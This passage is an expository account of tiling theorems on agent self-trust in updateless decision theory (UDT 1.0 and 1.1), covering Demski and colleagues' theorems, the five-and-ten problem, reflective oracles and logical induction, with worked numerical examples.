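1. Let π be any policy that includes a self-modifying action. By construction, eff(π) includes none.
2. There is nothing left in eff(π) to replace, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
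4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is another policy that is just as good and involves no self-modification.

In the table, for instance, both policies that begin with rewiring are worth exactly as much as "pretend, pay".

The word "strictly" matters because the agent may be indifferent. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it may rewire itself. This still counts as trust, because the agent does not prefer the change.

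The proof also doesn't require the agent's prior to be reasonable. Suppose an agent is wrongly certain that Omega's coin always lands heads. It values paying at −$10 and refusing at $0, so it refuses. It also doesn't want to rewire itself to pay, because it expects that would only lose it $10. The theorem applies equally to this agent and to a sensible one, so it shows that an agent's way of deciding is stable, but not that it is good.

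### Why a valid theorem disappoints its authors

Demski and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as "not very satisfying", mainly because it involves no trust. The agent chooses its responses to the announcement and to Omega's request together, in a single maximisation. At the announcement, it has already chosen to pay, so it does not have to ask whether it can rely on itself to do so.

In the formal statement of UDT 1.1 in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the algorithm finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input. When an input arrives, the algorithm returns the output that the mapping specifies. If it remembers the mapping, it never has to calculate another expected utility. It could instead repeat the whole calculation each time, but Demski and colleagues point out that it still wouldn't be doing any significant reasoning about its other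 decisions.

They also object that nobody could build a powerful agent this way. Consider an agent that makes only twenty yes-or-no observations before it acts. It can find itself in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different situations. If it has two possible actions in each, the number of policies is

2^1,048,576,

which has more than 315,000 digits. Printed at 3,000 digits a page, the number would fill over a hundred pages.

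If each response affected only what happened in its own situation, the agent could find the best policy by making about a million separate comparisons, which is easy for a computer, instead of comparing all these policies one by one. This shortcut doesn't work in general for problems like counterfactual mugging, where a response in one situation can affect the payoff in another. Even where it works, each further yes-or-no observation doubles the number of situations. With 300 observations, the table for a single policy would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

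UDT 1.1 also gives the whole task to the agent's earliest self. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises this as a difficulty for updateless theories. The agent has to evaluate its reactions to every observation while it is still ignorant and "smaller" than the agent that will face the situation. A realistic planner would settle some details and trust its later self to work out the rest.

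The Vingean principle requires a tiling result to allow for a trustor that cannot predict the trustee's choices. Theorem 1 fails this requirement because, under UDT 1.1, the trustor wrote the trustee's complete table of responses and so knows it. The trustor may not know which response the trustee will give, but only because it doesn't know how the coin will land. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a later self that reaches a better decision by thinking further.

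The proof's logic is sound, and a mathematician can follow all four steps without knowing which policy the agent will choose. The problem is that the agent, whose self-trust is supposed to be the subject of the theorem, has to know its whole policy.

### The case for starting with an ideal agent

Demski and colleagues accept that tiling theorems are a long way from giving practical advice about AI systems. They started with abstract rationality because it is the easiest place to start, and hope to make the theorems more realistic step by step. As far as they knew, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT before, although Dai had introduced the theory some fifteen years earlier. *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS, gives a similar reason for studying self-trust before human trust in AI: self-trust is the simpler case and already difficult. The profile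 also stresses that researchers must keep track of the assumptions in any argument for safety.

This research may take too long. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 description of his research programme, Demski suspects that few people work on tiling partly because they expect powerful AI to arrive before such abstract results become useful. He knew of no one else from the earlier research who was still working on it. One reader of his proposal suggested aiming for something easier by assuming that a system's learning algorithm stays fixed and only what it learns becomes more powerful. Demski replied that if researchers don't understand the algorithm, they can't rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement. This is a reason to study self-modification even in systems that aren't meant to modify themselves, but it doesn't show that the theory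 will be ready in time.

Theorem 1 makes the remaining problem more precise by showing that an agent has nothing to gain by rewriting itself if the world is fair and one calculation fixes every response. An agent in a fair world can therefore have a motive to rewrite itself only if it makes its decisions separately and expects some later decision to differ from the one it would choose now.

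## Choosing one response at a time and trusting the rest

Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.0, makes each decision separately. When the agent observes o, it chooses only its response to o:

π*(o) = argmax E(u | π*(o) = a), over the actions a available at o.

As in UDT 1.1, E is the expectation under the agent's prior, so the agent doesn't update on o before choosing. For each action a, it calculates the expected utility of being an agent that responds to o with a, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, where only the response to Omega's request affects the payoff, this gives the same answer as UDT 1.1.

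Choosing one response at a time takes much less computation. An agent with twenty yes-or-no observations and two possible actions compares two expected utilities when it has to act, where UDT 1.1 compares 2^1,048,576 policies. But the agent has to treat its other responses as facts it is unsure about. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on a discussion forum, points out that the agent does know something about them, just as people know they are unlikely to walk straight into a wall. The agent's probabilities for its own actions therefore affect the expected utilities it calculates.

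### The red and green buttons

Those probabilities can lead the agent to adopt a bad policy, as Dai noticed in 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with two buttons. An experimenter asks the agent to press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

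Suppose that on the second occasion the agent gives probability q to having pressed red on the first, whichever button it presses now. Then

red is worth q × $5, and green is worth (1 − q) × $10.

Red is better when 5q > 10 − 10q, or when q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. The same calculation applies to the first press, so an agent that expects to press red will press red twice and get $5, and its expectation will be correct. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the four complete policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and always presses green.

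UDT 1.0 makes this mistake only because the experimenter tells the agent which occasion it is. If the two occasions looked the same, they would count as one observation with one response, and the agent would compare $10 for green with $5 for red.

The agent doesn't have to lose its memory, though. In LessWrong's version, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Here too, one prize is twice the other, so UDT 1.0 takes the $10 if it thinks the probability that it would take the $10 in the other case is above 2/3.

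A designer could avoid the mistake by giving the agent a prior under which it probably presses green. The agent would still be a legitimate UDT 1.0 agent, and it would do well in this game. But the designer would have to know the right answer beforehand, both for this game and for every other game of the same kind the agent might meet.

An agent with a less favorable prior has a motive to change itself. Suppose that at the first press it can also rewire itself to press green the second time, and that the change survives its memory loss. If it thinks it will otherwise press red with probability 0.9, its best option without rewiring is to press red, which is worth $4.50. Pressing green and rewiring itself is worth $10. A theorem that UDT 1.0 trusts itself therefore needs an assumption that excludes such cases.

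### Assuming that separate choices agree

The most direct assumption is that they never arise. Demski and colleagues call it Policy Coordination. If some complete policy π is at least as good as the policy the agent actually follows, then at every observation o,

E(u | π*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π*(o) = the agent's actual response to o).

In other words, each response in π must also look at least as good as the agent's own response when the agent considers it separately. This prevents the agent from getting stuck with a policy it could improve only by changing several responses together. An agent that presses red at q = 0.9 violates the assumption. Pressing green twice is worth more than pressing red twice, but pressing green on either occasion alone looks worse than pressing red.

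Theorem 2 states that, given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that at some observation o the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every action that leaves it unmodified. Then m is its actual response to o.
2. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is worth exactly as much as its actual policy.
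3. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to o must be worth at least as much as m.
4. But the effective policy contains no self-modifying actions, so its response to o leaves the agent unmodified. This contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Demski and colleagues prefer this theorem to the one for UDT 1.1, because the agent now chooses each response while uncertain about the others. They are still dissatisfied, because the agent's trust in itself has little to do with how it decides. That trust comes from what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

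Policy Coordination is also hard to check, because anyone who wants to know whether the theorem covers a particular agent has to compare complete policies. The agent itself can act without comparing them, which is the main attraction of UDT 1.0.

### The proof of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about the agent's knowledge of how it makes decisions. The approach grew out of work that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen did during an internship at MIRI.

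Suppose the agent observes o and is considering a self-modifying action m. Under the assumption of **Limited Self-Modification**, m changes exactly one entry in the agent's policy, forcing some response g to a different observation o′. The action g is not itself self-modifying, so one modification can't set off another. We can call the response to o the agent's choice "now" and the response to o′ its choice "later", although the theorem doesn't involve time.

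As before, m has a harmless double, which looks the same from outside but doesn't force any response. Under **Fine-Grained Fairness**, m is worth exactly as much as its double would be, supposing the agent responds to o′ with g anyway. For example, rewiring yourself to press green is worth the same as pretending to rewire yourself and then pressing green.

The proof is a chain of seven quantities, each less than or equal to the next. In the table, "unmodified" means that the agent takes some action now that leaves the agent unchanged.

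| Line | Quantity | Why it is at least as great as the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The value of m | |
| 2 | The value of m's double now and g later | Fine-Grained Fairness (the two are equal) |
| 3 | The highest value of any unmodified action now and g later | The double is one of the unmodified actions |
| 4 | The highest value of any unmodified action now and any response later | g is one of the responses |
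| 5 | The highest value of any unmodified action now and, later, whichever response belongs to the best pair | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 6 | The highest value of any unmodified action now and, later, whichever response scores highest by itself | Action Coordination (the two are equal) |
| 7 | The highest value of any unmodified action now | Knowledge of Decision Procedure (the two are equal) |

Line 7 is therefore at least as great as line 1, so the agent has an action that is at least as good as m and doesn't modify the agent.

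Lines 3 and 4 require no assumptions about the agent, because replacing a particular option with the best available one can't lower the value. The agent considers each later response by name in line 4, but only by description from line 5 onwards.

Under **Action Coordination**, which takes the proof to line 6, the agent is certain that two calculations will give the same answer. The first finds the best pair of responses and takes the later response from it. The second is UDT 1.0's calculation, which scores each later response separately. **Knowledge of Decision Procedure** is the assumption that the agent is certain it follows UDT 1.0. The agent therefore already believes that it will give whichever response scores highest by itself, so line 7 can drop that supposition without changing the result.

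An earlier variant of the proof, which Demski and colleagues include in an appendix, uses a stricter assumption than Action Coordination. The agent must be certain that learning one of its responses would never change which response is best elsewhere. The button game cannot satisfy this assumption, because the better choice, green or red, is whichever matches the other press.

Action Coordination allows the button game, but there it limits the theorem to agents that can predict their own choices. The prizes make it obvious that pressing green both times is best, so an agent that is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 and that UDT 1.0's calculation will agree must also be certain that it will press green. An agent that is only 70 per cent sure of pressing green later will value a green press now at $7 without rewiring and $10 with it. In a harder problem, an agent might know that the two calculations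 agree without knowing what answer either will give.

Limited Self-Modification also does more than simplify the proof. Suppose the experimenter asks for three presses and pays $10 if all are green, $5 if all are red and nothing otherwise. The agent is sure that it will press red each time, but can still put a value on the alternatives. Forcing one later press to be green can't help, because the other will still be red. Action Coordination covers only two responses at a time, so this agent satisfies it too. But if the agent could force both later presses together, it would press green now, rewire itself to press green both times and get $10 instead of $5.

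Demski and colleagues admit that these restrictions on self-modification are severe, and expect that they can be relaxed considerably. They also expect some limits to remain, particularly for agents that learn. An agent never finishes seeing the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't learn from experience how good such changes are. The current theorem doesn't cover an agent that builds a new machine to replace itself, since doing so could change all its responses at once.

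### Knowing that an action is best and knowing which action it is

In symbols, Knowledge of Decision Procedure is

p(π*(o) = argmax E(u | π*(o) = a)) = 1.

What the agent is certain of depends on how it understands the argmax in this formula. Demski and colleagues use special quotation marks for expressions whose value must be filled in before the agent considers the sentence, much as a mailing program puts a customer's name into a standard letter. If the argmax had these marks, the agent would be certain of a sentence such as "I press green". The argmax doesn't have them, so the agent is certain only that it does whatever scores highest.

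The agent therefore knows how it will decide without having to know what it will decide, so Demski and colleagues consider Theorem 3 compatible with the Vingean principle.

The agent does need an unusual ability to reason about itself, because several of the formulas involve its expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest rebuilding the proof in a system like the one that Paul Christiano and others designed for such reasoning, but no real computer could run it.

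Faith in Joint Argmax causes more difficulty. If the choice now makes no difference to the outcome, the assumption reduces to

E(u | later, whatever scores highest) ≥ the highest value of E(u | later, b) for any response b.

This inequality requires the agent to value its choice as highly as if it knew what the choice was, even though it doesn't have to know. It would be fairly harmless to assume only that the agent knows its choice will achieve the highest score, whatever that score is. Because the inequality requires more than that, Demski and colleagues call the assumption almost a violation of the principle.

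For example, suppose the agent will have to choose between two options tomorrow, and nothing it does today affects them except that it could rewire itself to take a particular one. By its prior, the first option is worth 7 and the second is worth 5. These figures take a long calculation, so the agent starts out thinking that its calculation is equally likely to pick either. It therefore values leaving the choice until tomorrow at

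½ × 7 + ½ × 5 = 6.

By Fine-Grained Fairness, it is worth 7 for the agent to rewire itself to take the first option. The agent prefers to do this, although its later self would have taken the first option anyway. The first four lines of the table are all 7 and the last three are all 6, so the proof fails at Faith in Joint Argmax.

The agent can calculate today that the options are worth 7 and 5 and still not know what it will do tomorrow, because UDT 1.0 takes every expectation by the prior, and the prior doesn't change when the agent finishes a calculation. If the agent did revise its beliefs after calculating, it could infer that its later calculation will pick the first option. It would then value waiting at 7 and have no reason to rewire itself. It would trust its later self because it had predicted the choice.

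Being nearly sure is not quite enough. If the agent gives probability r to taking the first option, waiting is worth 5 + 2r, which is less than 7 unless r is 1. At 99 per cent it is 6.98, so the agent would still strictly prefer to rewire itself, although it would gain very little. (*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* later weakened the assumption to allow for a small shortfall of this kind, which passes through the rest of the proof without growing.)

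In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says that it is easy to trust someone if you can precisely anticipate everything they will do, but that this isn't realistic. The agent in the example, by contrast, knows exactly how its later self will decide and shares its goals and prior, but still doesn't trust it.

### Can the agent expect further thought to help?

This criticism of the assumption may be too harsh. Faith in Joint Argmax is an inequality, so it allows the agent to expect more from its later choice than from any option it could name today. People often expect this, as a chess player does when she decides to think for another minute.

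In Good's example of free information, two options were worth 7 and 5 to an agent that chose at once, but the agent could expect 7.5 if it first looked at a signal. Suppose the signal is the result of a calculation the agent hasn't yet done. The inequality then seems to hold, since 7.5 is more than 7, and the agent doesn't need to know exactly how good its choice will be. On this reading, the assumption expresses ordinary confidence in the value of thinking.

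The reading doesn't work with the other assumptions of Theorem 3. In Good's example, option one pays 10 or 4 with equal chance and option two always pays 5. Suppose the agent believes that its calculation will pick option one if it pays 10, and option two if option one pays only 4. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is certain to do what its calculation picks. So if it supposes that it takes option one, it can infer that option one pays 10. The figure for option one in the inequality is therefore 10, not 7. The agent still expects only 7.5 from its later choice, so the inequality fails.

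Fine-Grained Fairness then requires the agent, strangely, to assign a value of 10 to rewiring itself to take option one, even though an agent that takes option one whatever the calculation shows will get only 7 on average. Taking option one is good news as long as the choice depends on the calculation, but the rewiring removes this dependence. A more sensible agent would value the rewiring at 7 and its free choice at 7.5. It would trust itself for the same reason that Good's agent looks at the signal. But it would have to reject Fine-Grained Fairness to do so, and Theorem 3 would then no longer apply to it.

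The same difficulty arises for any agent whose expectations are coherent. Before such an agent knows what it will do, its estimate of the outcome is the average of its estimates for each response it might give, weighted by how likely it thinks each response is. This average is lower than the highest estimate unless the agent is certain it won't give any response with a lower value. If the agent also satisfies Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, Faith in Joint Argmax compares this average with the highest value. The agent can therefore satisfy all the assumptions only if it is certain that its later response will be one of the best. Unless several responses tie for best, it must know which response it will give.

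This is a stronger objection than the one Demski and colleagues raise. They worry that the agent has to know the value of its choice without knowing the choice. The objection here is that a coherent agent can hardly do this. An agent with limited computing power might escape the objection, since its estimates needn't be so coherent. But Demski and colleagues also conjecture that a good theory of such agents will require some of this coherence. For example, an agent's estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. The objection becomes harder to escape as the agent's estimates become more coherent.

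### The five-and-ten problem

If an agent can't trust itself because it is uncertain about its own choices, one possible fix is to give it complete knowledge. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program and its prior can work out its response to every observation. In the example with options worth 7 and 5, it would be certain that it would take the first, so it would value waiting at 7. But this knowledge creates a problem for UDT 1.0's formula.

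To evaluate the second option, the agent needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the second option. By the usual definition,

P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it won't do a, both numbers on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so the agent has no value for a to compare with the other option's. To compute the argmax, the agent must therefore have some uncertainty about what it will choose, at least until it has chosen.

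In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can go. An agent can take and keep either a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Probability theory then lets it believe anything about what would happen if it took the $10, including that it would get nothing. If it believes this, it takes the $5, as it expected.

The problem also arises for an agent that reasons by proof, even if it starts with no false beliefs. Suppose the agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much it gets if it takes each note. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this leads to more money, and otherwise takes the $10. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

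1. Suppose the agent's formal system proves φ. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of φ is then true, because the agent does get $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. So if the system proves φ, then φ is true. The system can follow this reasoning and prove it.
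4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves φ.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that it gets nothing if it takes the $10. The proof contains no error, but it doesn't show what the agent would have got by taking the $10. To compare its options, an agent needs another way to suppose that its program returned an output that it never returns. These suppositions are called logical counterfactuals. In 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presented logical counterfactuals and the choice of whole policies as two recent insights that pointed towards promising research. UDT 1.1 chooses whole policies, but it too has to consider policies that the agent won't follow.

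*Coherent Care*, an essay on what makes a decision problem a fair test, considers agents whose beliefs match how often things happen, including how often they take each action. Such an agent assigns probability zero to any action it never takes. Evidential decision theory and UDT 1.0 both rely on conditional expectations, so neither can evaluate such an action. The essay discusses three possible repairs.

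The simplest repair is for the agent never to take an action to which it assigns probability zero. But then whoever supplies the agent's beliefs can make it take any action by assigning probability zero to all the others, and a bad prior can exclude good actions for no reason.

Another repair is to suppose that the agent's hand trembles, so it takes each action with at least some tiny probability. Every conditional expectation is then defined. Suppose that in the example with 7 and 5 the agent trembles and takes the second option one time in a thousand. Its later choice is then worth 0.999 × 7 + 0.001 × 5 = 6.998. If rewiring always works, as it does in Theorem 3, the agent would still gain 0.002 by forcing the first option, since that removes the tremble. This gain approaches zero as the probability of a tremble does, so the agent very nearly trusts itself, but it also predicts its own choice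 correctly 999 times in a thousand.

The third repair requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about everything except which action it will take. These include beliefs about what would happen given each action, and one might claim that the agent needs only these to choose well. This repair would deal with the zeros, but it doesn't explain where the agent gets its conditional beliefs about actions it never takes.

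Rare actions cause similar trouble for an agent that learns from experience, even when their probability isn't zero. *Coherent Care* points out that the agent will have little evidence about actions it seldom takes. If an unlucky prior makes it wrongly expect one of them to be catastrophic, it will avoid that action and never discover the mistake. So the agent has to explore occasionally or accept that it may miss good options.

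### One prior for both decisions

Even if an agent could satisfy every assumption of Theorem 3, it would be trusting a very similar agent. All seven lines of the proof use the same utility function and the same prior. The later self has made an observation that the earlier self hasn't, but doesn't use it to evaluate the options better. It scores each response by E(u | π*(o′) = b), the same value the earlier self would get if it did the calculation. The earlier self can be uncertain only about the result of that calculation.

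Like UDT 1.1, UDT 1.0 can still make its response depend on what it observes. But the prior determines how much the agent can infer about the world from o′, so the later self can't correct a mistake in the prior that the earlier self would also make.

The theorem doesn't extend to a trustee with different beliefs. Suppose today's agent values two options at 7 and 5, and its successor, which has a different prior, values them at 5 and 7. Even if today's agent knows that the successor will faithfully follow UDT 1.0, once it works out that the successor will take the second option, it will value leaving the successor alone at 5 and forcing the first option at 7. The successor's prior may be much more accurate, but the theorem gives today's agent no reason to think so. The theorems about deference, by contrast, assume that the agent believes the other party knows more.

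This matters most in the cases that prompted the research, such as Deep Blue and its programmers, where the trustee chooses better than the trustor. A later self in Theorem 3 can do better than its predecessor only by finishing a calculation that both would do the same way. It can't notice a consideration that the prior left out, or find a better way to estimate what a position is worth.

Demski has since moved towards cases where the two parties differ. According to his MATS profile, he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now wants to model something a little closer to what happens at leading AI companies. In his model, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and another represents the progress of AI. He wants to know when one should trust the other. These agents update on what they learn, so unlike the agent in Theorem 3, neither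 has to judge every choice from a fixed starting point.

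## Perfect self-prediction and limited computation

The agent in Theorem 3 needs probabilities for its own later responses, but the theorem doesn't supply them. They are hard to obtain because when a reasoner and an agent try to predict each other, each prediction can depend on the other. Researchers have built two mathematical models of agents that can hold beliefs about agents like themselves. In one, the agent consults an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that gives correct answers about how every such agent behaves. In the other, called logical induction, the agent has limited time and assigns probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't finished.

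### Reflective oracles

The game of Matching Pennies shows how prediction can become circular. Anna and Boris each choose heads or tails. Anna wins a dollar if their choices match, and Boris wins a dollar if they don't. Suppose both players are programs that never choose at random, with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If Anna is going to choose heads and Boris can predict this, he will choose tails. But if Anna can predict that, she will choose tails too, contradicting the assumption that she chooses heads. Neither program can predict the other by running its code, because Anna's program would run Boris's, which would run Anna's, and so on without end.

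Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by making some answers random. In their model, a program can toss coins with any rational bias and can put questions to an oracle. A question consists of a program M, which must finish with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1, and a number p. The program M may itself consult the same oracle. If O(M, p) is the oracle's answer, the oracle is reflective when:

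- O(M, p) = 1 whenever M returns 1 with a probability greater than p;
- O(M, p) = 0 whenever M returns 1 with a probability less than p.

If M returns 1 with a probability of exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

A program can consult the oracle about itself and then do the opposite: M = 1 − O(M, ½). If M returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer 1, so M would always return 0, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out M returning 1 less than half the time, so M must return 1 exactly half the time. The oracle can then produce this behaviour by answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probabilities it must use depend on the program. For M = 1 − O(M, 0.7), the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that M returns 1 with probability 0.7.

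Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies these conditions for all programs at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain functions return some input unchanged. Here the fixed point is a set of probabilities for the oracle's answers, consistent with the behaviour of every program that relies on them.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, by the standards of causal decision theory. If u₀ and u₁ are the utilities that the actions would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

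(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

and then takes the action O(E, ½). This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. If action 0 yields $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 yields $15, with a utility of 0.75, then E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

In Matching Pennies, suppose Boris plays heads with probability b. Heads is worth b to Anna and tails is worth 1 − b. If action 1 is heads, the formula gives (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b, so Anna plays heads if b is above one half and tails if it is below. Boris wants to avoid a match, so he plays heads if Anna's probability of heads is below one half and tails if it is above. These rules are consistent only if both players choose heads with probability one half, and the oracle's random answers then decide each game.

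This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Textbook game theory starts from a list of players, but this model treats a player as part of the environment, in the same way as a program that describes a rock.

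Predicting the other players doesn't ensure a good result. Suppose two of these agents play the button game, in which both get $10 if both press green, $5 if both press red, and nothing otherwise. Under one reflective oracle, both press green. Under another, both press red, because each correctly learns that the other will. Under a third, each presses green with probability ⅓, so both buttons have the same expected payoff (⅓ × $10 = ⅔ × $5).

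### Looking up the successor's choices

Tiling research began with formal logic because logicians had well-developed tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked. Demski credits reflective oracles with solving this early problem, as they were among the first tools that let Bayesian agents have hypotheses about themselves. But in *Seeking Collaborators* he objects that they assume a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. Nothing in our universe seems able to do this. A theorem about trust that relied on prophecy would not meet the Vingean principle, because the trustor could look up what the trustee would do.

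In the dam example from the section on proof, the old program had to approve a successor that might face any of 10⁶⁰ instrument readings. With a reflective oracle, it could write a short program that picks a reading at random, computes the gate setting the successor would use, and returns 1 if that setting would let water over the top. Suppose the successor makes no random choices. If it would choose such a setting for even one reading, the short program returns 1 with probability at least 1/10⁶⁰. The old program therefore queries the oracle on whether the probability is above half that figure. One answer covers every reading, so the old program does not need to check whether the successor's proofs are reliable.

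Agents with an oracle can still be unsure of each other when they choose at random. Anna can't tell whether Boris's next penny will show heads, but she can find out how likely heads is by asking the oracle whether the probability is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to a range 1/1,024 wide. More thinking wouldn't reduce her remaining uncertainty, just as it wouldn't help her predict a coin toss. Boris therefore can't outthink her the way Deep Blue outthinks a weaker player who tries to predict its moves.

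Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources. They suggest that studying perfect reasoners inside their own environment could help show which features of realistic agents come from limited computation and which come from being part of the world they reason about. Demski's objection doesn't count against this use of perfect reasoners.

Later research has also brought the model closer to ordinary computing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know what game they are in. These strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach them by repeatedly revising its answers. But in general nobody can compute how long the program will need to get close, so an agent with a deadline can't count on the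 right answer in time.

### Probability and unfinished calculations

To model an agent with a deadline, we need to describe computational uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) contrast this with uncertainty about the world. If a computer's output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin, and Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from that observation. If the output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can change our beliefs just by thinking.

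Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about every truth of arithmetic because, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because a truth of arithmetic follows from anything, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free information, had recognised this problem by 1950.

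The Dutch book argument has the same flaw, since it lets the bookmaker do more arithmetic than the bettor. Suppose Carla hasn't calculated the digit, and will buy or sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated it can always make money from her. If the digit is a 7, he buys the ticket and collects $1. If it isn't, he sells her the ticket and keeps the 10 cents.

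The standard Dutch book argument faults a bettor for losing to a bookmaker who knows more arithmetic than she does, even though losing to one who had already seen how a coin landed wouldn't make her irrational. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that a bookmaker can exploit a bettor by knowing just one logical fact that she doesn't, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe.

Philosophers have been trying to relax these demands since at least 1967, when Ian Hacking proposed weaker versions of coherence and of the Dutch book condition. Under his proposal, a person's probabilities must respect only the logical relationships that person has worked out. In 1983 Daniel Garber tried to explain how a theory can gain support from facts that scientists already knew, as general relativity did from an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He suggested that a scientist can be uncertain whether a theory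 implies a given fact, so discovering that it does can count as evidence. Eells found flaws in both proposals. More recently, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have represented one mind by several sets of probabilities, each used for different choices, so a person can have information available for one task but not another. Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's idea into an account of how people should revise their beliefs on learning a logical fact. Hacking's approach still leaves open what probability to give a sentence before anyone has proved or refuted it.

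### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker Dutch book criterion, which requires only that no bookmaker limited to bets that can be found efficiently can win unlimited money from the reasoner while risking a limited amount.

In their model, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. A slow theorem prover also adds to a list of proved sentences each day. On day n, for example, the list might contain every sentence that can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

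A trader is a program that buys and sells shares. Each day it reads the prices so far and places its orders. It must do this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. A trader can profit without interpreting the sentences. If φ costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of holding $1 worth of shares.

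Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. They consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the sentences proved so far. Each labelling determines the value of the trader's total holdings. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

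Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than $5. After 100 days, the trader has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and gains another 50 cents every day after that. These prices therefore fail the criterion.

Traders' orders also have to vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a large change in orders. This prevents a paradox like the one about the program that does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell it. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. With continuous strategies, they neither buy nor sell at some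 price very close to 50 cents, and the market settles so close to 50 cents that traders can't exploit which side it is on. Reflective oracles avoid the paradox with random answers and logical inductors with gradual trading, but both proofs use a fixed-point theorem to find consistent values.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary computer program can produce such prices, given enough time. Their program combines a growing collection of traders into a single trading firm and gives each trader a limited budget. On each day n, the program searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the firm can never make more than $1 in total.

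### Learning a pattern before the proof

A logical inductor can recognise a pattern among mathematical facts long before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a program, prg, takes a whole number and, after a very long calculation, always returns 0, 1 or 2. No single proof covers all numbers, but running the program on a particular number proves the result for that number. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", and suppose its proof arrives on day 2ⁿ. The proof of φ₁₀ then arrives on day 1,024 and the proof of φ₃₀ on day 1,073,741,824.

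Imagine that the market always prices φₙ at 60 cents on day n. A cautious trader buys one share, waits for the proof and only then buys another:

| Day of purchase | Sentence | Day the proof arrives | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 2 | $0.40 |
| 2 | φ₂ | 4 | $0.80 |
| 4 | φ₄ | 16 | $1.20 |
| 16 | φ₁₆ | 65,536 | $1.60 |

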